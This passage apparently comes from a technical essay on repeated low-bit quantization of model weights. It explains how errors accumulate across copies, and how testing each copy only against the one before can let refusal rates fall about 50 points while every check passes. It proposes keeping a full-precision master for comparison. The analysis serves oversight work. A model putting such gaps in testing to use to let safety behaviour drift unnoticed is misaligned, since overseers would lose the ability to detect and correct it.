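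A chain of 4-bit conversions to unrelated grids would probably damage the model's writing within a few steps. Four independent errors of equal size add up to about twice the size of one. When Kaya doubled the rounding error in Qwen2.5-3B, the loss in log-likelihood rose about sixfold, to 0.855 nats per token. A loss that large cuts the probability of a typical token by more than half, and whoever maintained the model would notice the damage.

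Smaller errors could go unnoticed for longer, but they also take longer to matter. Over the same range, the steps of an 8-bit grid are one seventeenth the size of a 4-bit grid's. If the errors are independent, 17², or 289, conversions at 8 bits disturb the weights as much as one at 4 bits. If the errors were all in the same direction, 17 conversions would be enough.

Testing each copy only against the one before it can miss a large cumulative change. With 10 percent churn and 562 prompts, a 2-point shift has an interval from about −0.2 to 4.2 points. The interval includes zero, so the shift isn't significant, and the whole interval is within a 5-point tolerance. Twenty-five copies in a row could pass such a test even though the last one's refusal rate is 50 points below the original's. The EU code may allow such a chain, since its conditions for a reference model don't explicitly require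 outside testing of that model. Comparing every copy with the original would reveal the drift after a few steps.

The simplest way to avoid accumulating errors is to keep the original weights and make every new version from them. Each version then contains the error of only one conversion, so the twenty-fifth is typically no further from the original than the first. A bad conversion also doesn't affect later versions, because they aren't made from it.

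For this to work, the maintainers must be able to run the master, or at least have a large set of its saved replies and token probabilities. Running the master is much better, because saved replies cover only the prompts that somebody thought to include. If the system keeps learning, the maintainers would have to save a new full-precision master after each round of training they approve. Rounding errors would still not build up from one version to the next, but any change the training made to the system's goals would carry over into every later copy.
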